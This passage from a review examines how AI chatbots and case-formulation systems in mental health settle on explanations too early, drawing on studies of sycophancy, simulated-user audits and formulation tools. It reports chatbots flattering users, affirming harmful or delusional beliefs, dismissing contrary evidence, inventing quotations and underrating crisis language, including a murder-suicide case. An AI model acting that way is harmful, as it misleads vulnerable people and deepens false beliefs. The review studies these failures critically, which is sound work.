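The therapists asked about two questions for every suggestion they made, compared with about one for every two suggestions from the chatbots. Length accounts for some of this difference, since the chatbots wrote more than three times as much. Per thousand words, the chatbots made fewer suggestions than the therapists (about 5, compared with 8), but they also asked far fewer questions (2, compared with 17), so length can't explain the lack of questions.

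The therapists also commented on some of the chatbots' replies. One pointed out that Pi was giving the man advice about love without knowing whether he had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Pi had also told him that it was unfortunate she had reacted with anger and threats, and that he deserved someone who respected him. Another therapist thought this might be unfair to the girlfriend, since Pi had heard only his side.

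In the other conversation, Replika said that the person seemed to have symptoms of social anxiety. Half of the therapists liked this wording because it described symptoms without telling the person they had a condition. The other half thought a layperson would hear a diagnosis based on only two messages. The label was correct, because the researchers had written the character to have social anxiety, but Replika offered it before checking much, which is what matters for premature closure.

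The scripted messages stayed the same whatever the previous reply had been, so questions never got an answer. The study therefore shows that the therapists were more inclined to ask questions, but not whether those questions would have uncovered anything. Some of the difference may also reflect a professional norm, because the therapists mostly believed that therapy is about inquiry and not advice. The chatbots are now more than two years old, although the more recent models in the previous section's tests also often answered without asking questions.

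### Scoring whole sessions

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues, tested how a chatbot handles a full therapy session, which a few scripted replies can't show. Sixty-five young adults in mild to moderate distress each had one session of cognitive behavioral therapy with a chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to rate human therapists.

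*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1 points, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. It did better than the humans on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but worse on the skills that a case formulation depends on: identifying a person's key beliefs, helping them discover things for themselves, and fitting the treatment to them.

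The chatbot's design may have contributed to this. A second model monitored the conversation and signaled when the first should move from understanding the problem to treating it, based partly on how much time had passed. In a 30-minute session, the chatbot could therefore have started an intervention because of the time, whether or not it had gathered enough information. A human therapist on a tight schedule might do the same.

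The comparison with humans is weak. Herbener and colleagues took the human scores from other studies, which had different clients and raters, and their own raters knew they were scoring a chatbot. Humans scored 0.30 standard deviations higher overall but only 0.08 higher in the six best studies, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot did better in five studies of medium quality. So most of the human advantage must come from the remaining studies, which were presumably the weakest.

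Other systems may do better. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes a randomised trial in which 227 people had a live session with an ordinary language model, the same model with the company's clinical reasoning software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing which was which. According to the company's announcement in City AM, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, about 74% of the sessions with the added software outscored the top tenth of human sessions. The software also raised scores by 43% over the same kind of model without it. If independent trials confirm these results, weak performance on this scale is a problem with particular designs rather than chatbots in general.

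Even a perfect score would not show whether the chatbot had avoided premature closure, because a rater sees only what came up in the session. If Dana never mentions her ten days of high energy, a warm and well-structured session about her cancelled evenings could get excellent marks, and the rater could not tell from the transcript that anything was missing.

### Agreeing with the user's own explanation

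When a doctor settles on an explanation too early, it is usually the doctor's own, but in a chatbot conversation it often comes from the user. Suppose Dana writes, "My friends are sick of me, so I've stopped answering them." A chatbot might reply that it hurts to be let down and that she deserves friends who make an effort. This reply is kind, but it treats her guess about her friends as a fact. It also supports the withdrawal that, in the first formulation of her case, keeps her depressed. The chatbot could instead say that this sounds lonely and ask what her friends have said or done. That would be just as sympathetic and would leave open whether she is right.

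This is a form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user rather than be accurate. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) uses the term "implicit sycophancy" for replies that sound supportive but affirm a harmful belief. Such replies are hard to detect automatically because a model grading them may give them credit for politeness and empathy.

The same thing can happen without the model saying it agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models explicitly endorse what a user has done. The paper's 2025 preprint noted that a model can also endorse a view silently. If someone writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the model goes straight to suggestions, it has taken X for granted. That is very close to what this reference calls an implicit formulation.

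Something similar to diagnostic momentum can also happen when a chatbot restates Dana's guess about her friends in better prose, perhaps adding a psychological term and a list of signs to look for. The guess then seems to have an outside source, although nobody has added any evidence.

### How agreement affects people

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models on average said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of them.

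For another test, Cheng and colleagues wrote 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful or dishonest actions, and reported an endorsement rate of 47%. That rate counts only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on about 1,430 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all 6,560. The researchers say their results also hold under broader definitions that include implicit endorsement.

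The forum result gives a rough estimate of how much a chatbot's agreement should change a user's confidence. Suppose a model agreed with every user who was in the right and, as in the test, with 51% of those in the wrong. The likelihood ratio for its agreement would be 100/51, or about 2. A user who started out 50% confident of being in the right should be at most 66% confident after the model agrees. If the model agreed with everyone, its agreement should not change the user's confidence at all.

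Sycophantic replies affect how people judge conflicts. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic model then rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among another 804 people, who read about an invented conflict and a single AI reply. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

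In the live experiment, people became surer of their own account of a conflict after discussing it with a chatbot that had no independent knowledge of what happened. That fits premature closure, since nobody had checked the account. The experiment can't show that people became more wrong, because nobody heard the other side. The conflicts were also fairly minor, the participants weren't seeking help with a mental health problem, and the researchers measured intentions instead of what people later did.

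It is also unclear how much of the effect came from agreement. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply took the forum's side, so a gap between the groups could come from agreement making people surer, disagreement making them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison, a neutral model that presents several perspectives. Two of its studies also include a model that challenges the user.

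People rated the sycophantic replies as about 9% better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This matters because developers train models partly on which replies people prefer. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing. It also cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its model too flattering. GAO notes that sycophancy has no universal off switch, and that reducing it takes changes to a model's instructions, training and other settings.

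In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), therapy experts had mixed views on whether chatbots should agree with clients. One thought agreement helps when a client needs validation, while several others thought that agreeing by default would hold the client back. One critic said that a system which treats everything as right feels as if it isn't listening. Another wanted the chatbot to challenge the client later, as the conversation develops. That is harder than simply agreeing less, because the chatbot has to judge when someone is ready.

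### Simulated users with mental health problems

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) tested how chatbots respond to more vulnerable people. The audit, SIM-VAIL, used a language model to simulate users with one of five problems: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user also had one of six goals, such as having a belief confirmed, getting reassurance, or getting help with a risky plan. The researchers ran every combination three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on each of 13 kinds of risk.

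The audit is named after "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", exchanges in which replies that would be harmless or helpful for most people worsen a particular user's problem. Suppose Dana had opened a chatbot at four in the morning during her ten days, wide awake and certain that she had found the right business at last. Enthusiasm and a list of next steps would be a normal response to a business idea, but they would have helped her spend her savings faster.

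The replies were most concerning for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and least concerning for those with OCD. Mentally healthy simulated users who made the same kinds of request got safer replies. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02.

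Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and shared the scoring with another Claude model. The researchers therefore retested it with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism because 1.9 is still below 3.02. The ranking may well be right, but this check can't confirm it because they don't report retesting the other chatbots, so the scores being compared come from different judges.

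Scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, which a single-message test would miss. Some of that rise probably comes from the method. The simulated user was told to plan messages likely to produce an unsafe reply, and the conversation ended once it judged that it had succeeded. A real person would seldom try so deliberately to get a bad answer, although a real conversation can also last far longer than ten turns.

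The most useful part of the audit for understanding closure is an experiment in which the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one. They then let the conversation continue and compared it with a continuation from the original reply. The chatbot's next reply was safer after the replacement, and a difference of about 0.4 points lasted for the five turns they followed. The experiment is similar to the test suggested earlier for Dana's transcript, which would replace the sentence about depression. The result suggests that one early reply can modestly influence later ones. However, each reply was scored with the preceding conversation visible to the judge, so a worse history may also have affected the scores.

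Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. For example, more empathy could make a chatbot less likely to help with something dangerous but also encourage people to depend on it. The worry is reasonable, but they didn't test it. In their data, a single underlying factor accounted for 62% of the variation across the 13 kinds of risk, so chatbots that did badly on one kind tended to do badly on most of the others. A second factor, accounting for about 9%, separated harms such as dependence and avoidance from harms such as stigma and danger to others. To test for this trade-off, researchers would need to make one chatbot more empathetic and measure both kinds of harm before and after.

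The audit is only indirect evidence about closure because its scores reflect whether a reply reinforced a harmful belief, not whether it explored other explanations. A chatbot could get a near-perfect score by being careful and kind and suggesting a doctor, without asking Dana anything about her past. Clinicians who rated the same replies also agreed only modestly with one another (a correlation of 0.41), a familiar problem in studies of diagnostic error.

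### Reports of people drifting into delusions

Some people have developed strange or delusional beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it, which is much more than settling on an explanation too soon. But a chatbot that keeps elaborating on a user's explanation could make either problem worse.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) reviews several publicly reported cases. In one, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In exchanges he had posted online, the chatbot appeared at several points to validate his belief that his mother had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. In another, a man previously diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder died. Clinicians have also described users whose convictions grew stranger over days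 or weeks.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that over a third of chatbot messages summarised what the user had said, and 37.5% gave the user or their ideas grand significance. One chatbot told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". When users came across evidence against their beliefs, chatbots sometimes dismissed it. Summarising is a standard therapy technique and does no harm by itself, but the chatbots in these logs tended to summarise the user's idea, extend it a little and then praise the extended version. The user got back a bigger claim than they had made.

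*Position* describes press reports of a similar problem. Some users said they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation when it could have offered an ordinary explanation. Relatives who read the exchanges thought the users had come to treat its supportive phrases as evidence for that interpretation.

This evidence doesn't show how often such spirals happen, because the logs come from people who had already gone through one and newspapers cover the worst cases. With so many users, some will become psychotic while using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect. If, for illustration, one young person in 10,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 820 people a year among the 8.2 million young Americans who asked chatbots for mental health advice, and many of them would have alarming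 transcripts.

The cases don't establish cause either, because the illness may come first. During her ten days of high energy, Dana was awake for about 21 hours a day and full of ideas. If she'd had a chatbot then, she would probably have sent it thousands of messages. Someone who read them later could easily conclude that the chatbot had caused her mania, even though the mania was why she wrote so much. Mania and heavy chatbot use could also make each other worse.

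Transcripts alone are not enough to judge a person's state of mind or risk. Morrin points out that people in very different states of mind can write similar things, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. He wants clinicians to report suspected cases, and patients to donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. He also proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel and whether they would still consider evidence against their view. Those questions would be just as useful for studying ordinary closure.

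The lack of good figures doesn't mean that such cases are rare or that chatbots play no part. Chatbots plausibly contribute to some real cases, since Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that agreement can make ordinary people surer of their own account, and SIM-VAIL shows that some chatbots reinforce the beliefs of simulated users with psychosis. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, though it has since reported that a later version of GPT-5 held up better over 40 turns.

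### Trials in which people felt better

Chatbots have also helped people. Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng En Xi, 2026) summarises the trial, in which Heinz and colleagues studied adults with significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder. Those who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list.

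A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it get no attention and have no new reason to expect improvement. It can show that Therabot was better than waiting, but not which part of using it helped. ReachMD reports another trial that compared a conversational AI with face-to-face therapy and a control group. Three months after treatment, the AI group was less anxious and depressed than the control group and reported higher well-being than the face-to-face therapy group. There was no clear difference for post-traumatic stress disorder.

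Limbic's data from ordinary use are harder to interpret, because people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using its software. Among nearly 9,000 users, 51.7% of those with the most exposure to the software recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. Greene-Sanders (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves.

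If these benefits are real and lasting, they would matter a great deal to the people who felt better, but they would be weak evidence that a chatbot had understood anyone's problem correctly. In the earlier example, Dana's therapist was 70% sure that withdrawal was keeping her depressed. On the same invented figures, if Dana improves after eight weeks of activities, the therapist's confidence should rise only to 78%.

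If she has bipolar disorder, her depression may also lift by itself, because bipolar episodes come and go. Her depression score would then fall, and a trial would count her as a success. She would still not know that she was at risk of another period like the one in which she spent her savings. The man with the brain tumour felt better on steroids, and his doctors took that as support for the wrong diagnosis.

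If planning activities helps people with many different problems, a chatbot can still do a lot of good without a sound formulation for each of them. The trial in which people with phobias did about as well on someone else's plan as on their own supports this. The harm would fall mainly on the smaller number of people who need a different plan, and they can get worse even while a trial's average improves.

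To test the formulations themselves, researchers could have clinicians interview each participant before the trial and withhold the results from the chatbot. They could then check how many of the important facts from those interviews came up in the chatbot conversations. The clinician's results would include Dana's ten days, and researchers could read the transcripts to see whether the chatbot asked a question that led her to mention them.

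## AI systems that write and update a case formulation

An ordinary chatbot doesn't state its formulation, so anyone who wants to check it has to infer it from the advice. If a system writes its formulation down, which a language model can do in seconds, a clinician can check it directly. Researchers have mostly tested whether experts think these written formulations read well, and much less often whether the model revises them when the client says something that doesn't fit.

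### What experts find missing

In *AI meets psychology*, Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025) asked seven models available in July 2024 to formulate three published cases, one each of depression, social anxiety and burnout. Five clinical psychologists rated the formulations from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable. Every model averaged below 3, with scores ranging from 2.60 for Microsoft Copilot to 2.93 for ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

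The psychologists' comments are more informative than their scores. They complained that the models listed biological, psychological and social factors without explaining how these combined to produce the problem. A list for Dana might include her mother's depressions, the break-up and the cancelled evenings, but it would fit both of her formulations equally well, so it couldn't help anyone choose a plan. The models also inferred trauma or attachment problems without evidence, and one psychologist described the treatment plans as showing "foreclosure on trauma". ChatGPT-4 earned praise for calling its formulation a first step.

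The psychologists hardly agreed on the scores. The reliability of a single rater was 0.023, where 1 is perfect agreement, and averaging all five raters' scores raised it only to about 0.11. They may still have agreed about the models' faults, because reliability is also low when all seven models do about equally well and there are few real differences between them to agree on. But some raters were clearly stricter than others, so a different five might have put the average above 3. The raters also knew that a model had written everything, and they had no human formulations to compare it with.

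In *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation* (Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa, 2026), an expert in family therapy and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each formulated 25 invented cases of parenting stress. In some versions Claude also received relevant findings from a database built from the titles and abstracts of 1,544 papers. One psychologist scored all the formulations on seven-point scales without being told who had written them.

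| Average score | Claude, basic prompt | Claude with research findings | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5.36 | 5.64 | 6.20 |
| Correctness | 4.56 | 5.96 | 5.12 |
| Completeness | 4.60 | 6.12 | 4.32 |

"Correctness" here is one psychologist's opinion, and the psychologist may have guessed which formulations were human because the expert's were much shorter than Claude's. Research findings can also make a formulation look better supported than it is. Even if stressed parents tend to have children with more difficulties, that doesn't explain why this mother is exhausted.

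The psychologist found that at most 12% of any group's formulations, including the human expert's, contained factors that keep the problem going. The CBT experts in Spencer's survey considered such factors essential. The scoring may have been very strict, though, since the psychologist also found no recent history in any of the formulations.

Dai, Han and Xu (2026), in *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors*, gave GPT-4o real transcripts of the first three sessions with each of two clients. Clinical supervisors scored its formulations from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. It averaged 3.42 for coherence, 3.25 for comprehensiveness, 3.00 for specificity to the client and 2.92 for complexity. These scores overstate its typical performance, because the researchers generated three formulations for each prompt and sent the supervisors only the best one. Even so, the supervisors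 found the analysis superficial and formulaic, with too many theories piled together.

The models seem better at organising what a client has said than at explaining it. Ong and colleagues address explanation more directly with software that groups the processes mentioned in therapy sessions into clusters and then generates connections between them. They developed it on 77 transcripts from only six clients.

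A coherent formulation can still be premature. "She lost her partner, withdrew from her friends, and the withdrawal keeps her low" is a coherent account of Dana, but it leaves out the ten days. Tan, Yokotani and Dai all had their models write from material supplied in advance, so their studies can't show whether a model would revise its formulation when a client contradicted it.

### How CCDWiki separates guesses from findings

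Zhang, Song and colleagues designed CCDWiki to revise a case formulation (*CCDWIKI*, November 2026). One language model, the "advisor", keeps the formulation and plans the next move, and a second, the therapist model, writes the reply. The formulation follows a cognitive conceptualization diagram, a chart that CBT therapists use to link situations, thoughts, emotions and behaviour.

The advisor records the client's words and where they occurred, then labels whether they support, qualify, contradict or are irrelevant to each of its hypotheses. It can also propose new hypotheses. The therapist model's own words can provide context but never count as evidence, so an early guess about depression couldn't become evidence for itself. But if Dana replies "yes, that sounds right", her agreement might still count as evidence, because the words are hers even though the idea came from the chatbot.

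The advisor then decides which hypotheses belong in the working formulation, using this rule:

h ∈ A if and only if ρ(h, W₊, W₀, W₋) ≥ τ

Here h is the hypothesis and A is the set of admitted hypotheses. W₊, W₀ and W₋ are the client's supporting, qualifying and contradicting statements. The function ρ scores how well these statements together support h, and τ is the score required for that kind of hypothesis. The system admits a hypothesis only when the client's statements support it strongly enough. The rule therefore makes the system weigh contrary evidence before it accepts an explanation, but we can't tell how well it does this because Zhang and colleagues give no formula for ρ and no values for τ.

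Each hypothesis gets one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Provisional | The evidence is too weak, so the hypothesis can only guide exploratory questions |
| Commit | The hypothesis joins the working formulation |
| Carry | An admitted hypothesis stays because later statements still fit it |
| Revise | A version with better support replaces it |
| Retire | It leaves the working formulation because the evidence no longer justifies it |

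Suppose the hypothesis is that withdrawal keeps Dana's mood low, and the required score is 0.6 (the numbers here are invented). She has said that she cancels on her friends and feels awful alone in bed, which gives a score of 0.5, so the hypothesis is provisional. Then she writes, "I went out with my sister on Saturday and felt just as flat." The advisor records this as contradicting evidence, and the score falls to 0.3. The hypothesis remains provisional, so the therapist model may ask what Saturday was like, or when she last enjoyed being with people.

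The system is not allowed to suggest more outings, because CCDWiki treats planned activities as a way of changing an established pattern, which it allows only for admitted hypotheses. If Dana had said that Saturday lifted her mood for days, the score might have passed 0.6, and the system could then have committed to the hypothesis and suggested another outing.

The record keeps revised and retired hypotheses along with the evidence about them, so a clinician could see how the formulation changed and why. Other systems with a memory often don't keep this history. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained for counselling over several sessions. The model updates its notes and goals after each session, but it doesn't mark each hypothesis as a guess or a finding, or attach the evidence for it. A guess in its notes could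 therefore gather diagnostic momentum from session to session.

Some of CCDWiki's rules could delay a correction. When the advisor proposes a revised hypothesis, the old one stays in place until the new one has enough evidence. This prevents one stray remark from overturning a hypothesis, but it also favours whichever explanation came first, unless the advisor retires it outright. The system also reserves formal tests, such as behavioural experiments, for hypotheses it has already admitted. A therapist following Persons, by contrast, might want Dana's diary results before accepting that withdrawal is the problem. CCDWiki does allow questions that seek specific evidence while a hypothesis is provisional, so the difference may be small in practice.

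A harder problem is that the diagram has categories for things such as thoughts, emotions, beliefs and coping, but none for psychiatric or physical illness. The advisor could record Dana's ten days as an emotion or a behaviour, but it has no obvious place for the hypothesis that they were part of bipolar disorder, just as the Milan team had no place for explanations outside the family. Careful handling of evidence can't help much with an explanation the system can't record.

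### CCDWiki's results

Zhang and colleagues tested CCDWiki on 22 simulated cases held out of its training. Each conversation had 35 turns. The first ten were fixed, and Grok 4.5 played the client in the rest. Eight models played the therapist, with and without the advisor. The table shows their average score across the six parts of a CBT competence scale and their score on one part, collaboration.

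| Therapist model | Average, without → with CCDWiki | Collaboration, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 2.59 → 3.43 | 2.89 → 3.22 |
| InternLM3 8B | 2.91 → 3.43 | 3.10 → 3.42 |
| SoulChat | 3.46 → 3.66 | 3.86 → 3.72 |
| PsyChat | 3.46 → 3.64 | 3.83 → 3.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.10 → 3.27 | 2.10 → 1.87 |
| CBT-LLM | 3.65 → 3.81 | 3.35 → 3.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.78 → 3.83 | 3.42 → 3.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.62 → 3.62 | 3.08 → 2.48 |

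Two small models improved a lot, but the two large general-purpose models hardly improved. Zhang and colleagues don't report scores for individual cases or repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Even the large gains may have little to do with the formulation. Only the therapist model with CCDWiki also received a short instruction to act as a CBT therapist. GLM4 9B improved most in keeping its focus on CBT, from 1.76 to 3.77, and the instruction alone might have produced much of that gain. A fairer comparison would give the instruction to both versions.

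Collaboration fell for four of the eight models, most for DeepSeek. Perhaps a therapist model that has a plan for each reply leaves the client less room to shape the conversation. That would be an awkward side effect, because Kuyken and colleagues rely on the client to catch mistakes in the formulation.

The competence scores rate the system's replies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether it added, revised or dropped hypotheses correctly, the ability that matters most for premature closure. They also describe their comparison of the system's components as awaiting confirmation, so nobody yet knows what the evidence record contributes.

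Researchers could measure revision by writing cases in which the client contradicts an accepted hypothesis at a known point, and counting how often the advisor drops it. They would also need cases in which the client only seems to contradict a correct hypothesis. Otherwise, a system that dropped every hypothesis at the first objection would get a perfect score.

### Changing the plan after a strain

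*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) treats the client's reaction to the therapist as the reason to change course. Its system, ALLY, simulates both sides of a CBT session. The client has a hidden state that records how strained the relationship is, and the counselor has to infer that strain from the conversation.

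If the counselor detects a slight strain, it checks in with the client for one turn. If the strain is serious, it pauses the plan and works through the steps of rupture repair, from pointing out the change to agreeing with the client on how to continue. It then notes what it has learned and rewrites the rest of the plan.

One simulated client, Marcus, fears being asked to leave the cinema for being there alone. The counselor keeps asking for his exact thoughts and bodily sensations, and his answers get shorter. When it asks about this, he says he felt pushed to come up with details. The counselor stops asking for exact thoughts, and the revised plan has Marcus sketch the fear in a way he finds comfortable.

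In 228 simulated sessions, the counsellor detected 57 of 59 serious strains and 95 of 117 slight ones within two turns, with very few false alarms. The simulated clients were programmed to show strain in recognisable ways, whereas real clients may hide it better. The simulator's own rules also determined when a strain had occurred. Twenty licensed therapists read a sample of the episodes and rated the appropriateness of the revised plans at 3.63 out of 5 on average. When Chai and colleagues removed the replanning step, a language model's rating of the counselling fell only from 4.84 to 4.66 out of 6. Removing repair lowered it to 4.22.

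ALLY mostly changes how the counselor works with a client, not how it explains the client's trouble. Its notes about Marcus cover how he wants to be asked about his fear, not why he has it. The counselor rewrote 231 goals across the sessions but replaced the CBT technique in only seven, partly because it is instructed to keep the technique unless the client refuses the activity itself.

If Dana went quiet at the suggestion of another outing, ALLY might find out that she feels pushed and offer a shorter one, but miss that the outings aren't helping. If she politely denied that anything was wrong, the counselor would go back to the original plan.

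### Several critics for one reply

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, June 2026) describes a system that answers people who post about their distress on Reddit. It searches their posts from the previous year, writes a short case formulation and drafts a reply. Before the person sees the reply, three critics comment on the draft, one on unhelpful thoughts, one on warmth and acceptance, and one on practical solutions. The system picks at most two of their suggestions, revises the reply and repeats the process.

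The critics improve the reply but don't revise the formulation behind it. If the formulation is wrong, they may only make the reply kinder and more practical.

MindTailor's search could also make a wrong formulation more likely, because it picks the old posts most similar in meaning to the new one. This has an effect like confirmation bias, even before the system has formed any hypothesis. If Dana posted about feeling low, the search would probably find her other posts about feeling low and miss one about a wonderful week with hardly any sleep. In her case it couldn't find that post anyway, because the ten days were two years ago.

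Han and colleagues' own example shows what can go wrong. Someone with a physically demanding job asks why they crash so badly after work. They often skip lunch because their medication suppresses hunger, and they are taking less than the prescribed dose and gradually increasing it. Their older posts describe a fear of medication. MindTailor's reply praises their "cautious approach" and suggests snacks, cooling breaks and talking to others in the community.

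Han and colleagues present this as a success because the reply fits the person's history. But the medication or the changed dose could be contributing to the crash, and the reply contains no question about this and no suggestion to tell the prescriber. Replies from two of the simpler systems in the comparison did mention a doctor. In this case, MindTailor seems to have used the history to agree with the person rather than to find out what was wrong.

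Fifty people rated replies to their own posts, giving MindTailor an average of 3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for an ordinary model that had the same history. The higher rating doesn't show that MindTailor understood them better, since people also rate sycophantic replies highly. Using three critics instead of one made the replies slightly better, according to a language model judge that preferred the three-critic version in 57% of comparisons.

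Han and colleagues also report that the system sometimes merged separate statements into a quotation the person never wrote, shifted dates by a year, or rated the risk as low when a post contained explicit crisis language. Recording where each statement came from, as CCDWiki does, would help with the invented quotations, because a simple program could check whether the words appear in the original. It wouldn't help with the underrated risk, because there the system misjudges words that are in the original.

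### A challenger in a medical system

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single language model plays five doctors who discuss a case. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses. Dr. Challenger's role is to attack the leading diagnosis by looking for signs of anchoring, pointing out contrary evidence and proposing tests that could prove it wrong. The other three doctors choose tests, control costs and check for mistakes.

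The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started each case with a few sentences about the patient and had to request all other information. OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, at an average testing cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance, but the average cost fell to $4,735. Most of the other models became clearly more accurate with the panel.

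The 2025 paper doesn't isolate how much of this came from Dr. Challenger. It compares five versions of the system, which differ in whether the panel can order tests, how it handles costs and whether several panels work in parallel, but all five include Dr. Challenger. Nori and colleagues credit the role after reading cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. They write that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction in these cases, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression.

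In their main example, a different role, Dr. Hypothesis, contributed more. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered expensive tests and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, and the patient admitted drinking it. Because the panel considered the right explanation from the start, no one had to argue it out of a wrong one.

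A direct test would run the same panel on the same cases with and without Dr. Challenger. A third version should replace the challenger's turn with another round of ordinary discussion, because any extra role lets the model reason at greater length. Since one model plays all five doctors, the challenger may also miss the same things as the doctor it is challenging. Researchers could check this by giving the role to a different model, which would be closer to an independent second opinion.

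## Which practices could carry over to AI tools, and which probably cannot

Giving a model the role of Dr. Challenger copies a human habit but may leave out whatever makes the habit useful. Four questions help to judge whether a practice would still work in an AI tool: what makes it work in people, whether the tool has that, whether anyone has tested the practice in an AI system, and what result would overturn the verdict. The last question matters because most verdicts in the table are based on simulated patients or inferred from studies of clinicians.

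| Practice | Verdict | What makes it work, and whether an AI tool has it | Direct evidence with AI | What would overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before explaining | Likely | New facts from the person. Yes | Models told to be careful ask more, but also withhold more | People reveal no more to a tool that asks first, or they leave |
| Keeping alternatives in a written record | Likely | A guess stays marked as a guess. Yes | Systems exist, but nobody has tested whether they revise correctly | Planted contradictions don't lead to revisions |
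| Asking a question that could count against the leading idea | Likely | The answer can lower confidence. Yes | A program that chose informative questions beat a model | Real users' answers don't separate the explanations |
| Scheduled symptom measures | Likely | Evidence arrives whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Yes, if the tool acts on it | Little or none | Giving a chatbot the scores makes no difference to users |
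| A bare instruction to reflect | Uncertain | Brings unused knowledge to mind. Partly | Mixed | Reflection reliably leads to better questions |
| A second model as critic | Uncertain | The critic makes different mistakes. Only partly | Models share many errors | The critic catches most errors in real conversations |
| Asking the user to confirm the formulation | Uncertain | The client knows things the therapist doesn't. Yes, but they may defer | Corrections get through, but agreement is hard to interpret | Users agree much more often with correct formulations than with wrong ones |
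| Supervision and accountability | Unlikely without people | An outsider can step in and answers for the result. No | Little or none | Automated review prevents as much harm as human review |
| Accounts from relatives | Unlikely without people | Relatives know what the client leaves out. No | Little or none | Users alone supply the same facts |
| Observing the person | Unlikely without people | Speech, movement and appearance. Not in text | Little or none | Voice or sleep data work as well as an examination |
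| Learning from follow-up | Unlikely without people | Clinicians find out whether they were right. Rarely | Little or none | Developers link chats to later diagnoses and errors fall |

### Asking, recording and measuring

Asking before explaining has the strongest case for carrying over to AI tools. It works in people because the answers are new evidence, and a chatbot can get the same evidence by asking the same question. Presacan and colleagues also found that models' diagnoses were less accurate when made too early in a psychiatric note than when made on time. Cautious instructions mostly made the models hold back, so telling a model to ask for the one fact that would most change its advice may work better. Researchers could compare the two instructions on the same conversations.

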